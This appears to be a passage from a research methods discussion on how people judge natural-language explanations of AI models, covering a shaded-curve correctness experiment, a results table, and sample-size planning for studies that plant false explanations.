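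*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts studies of AI errors by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. A study could record all three by noting whether a reader doubts the claim about foreign purchases, looks for it in the transcript, and acts on it. This would show where a warning could help, because someone who never doubts the explanation needs a different remedy from someone who doubts it but cannot check it.

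Baer and colleagues showed people a curve with a shaded region that supposedly marked what the classifier had used. They varied how wrong this explanation was by shifting the shading so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the true region | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

This is one of the most direct tests of whether a computed measure of an explanation's correctness matters to people. Correctness did matter, but unevenly. Raising it from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, and the difference between 85% and 100% was too uncertain to interpret. The explanations were shaded curves, so the same levels may not apply to English text. Still, raising an NLA's share of true claims from 10% to 20% may not help readers.

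Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used, so it is worth asking readers for their reasons as well as their predictions.

If 4 of the 20 items have planted false explanations, only 16 remain for the main comparison, which then needs about 123 people per group. Four planted items are enough to detect only a drop in accuracy of about nine points or more. Using more would make the test more sensitive but could make readers unusually suspicious. Readers should learn afterwards that some explanations were false, as Kim and colleagues' participants did.

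Little evidence exists on how people read this kind of tool. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that almost all research on how people use interpretability output concerns other methods, mostly ones that show which parts of an input mattered. Machine-learning practitioners place too much trust in those methods.

One result from Kim and colleagues suggests that better writing could make this problem worse. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves, and people relied less on wrong answers when they saw one of these, though the result is tentative with so few examples. Current NLAs often contradict themselves too, as with the three different names for Jonn Hart. An NLA that used one wrong name consistently would be easier to read, but its mistake might be harder to notice. A study that compares a rough NLA with a more polished one should therefore plant false claims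 in the explanations from both.
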